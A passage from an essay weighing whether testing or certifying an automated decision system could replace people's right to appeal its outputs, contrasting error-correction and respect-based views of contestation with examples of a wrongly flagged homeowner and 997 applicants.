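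How far testing could replace appeals also depends on what appeals are for. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) distinguishes theories that value contestation because it corrects errors from theories that value it as a form of respect. The paper is about courts, where people may have a claim to be heard even if being heard does not change the verdict. On the first view, certification could replace appeals wherever it prevented more errors at the same cost. On the second, denying people a chance to answer an accurate system would still wrong them.

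The argument from respect is harder to apply to a wrongly flagged homeowner who would rather not have to appeal. She would probably feel more respected if the city checked its evidence before writing to her. The case for letting the 997 applicants appeal does not depend on respect, however, because no test of the model will remove the defaults from their files.
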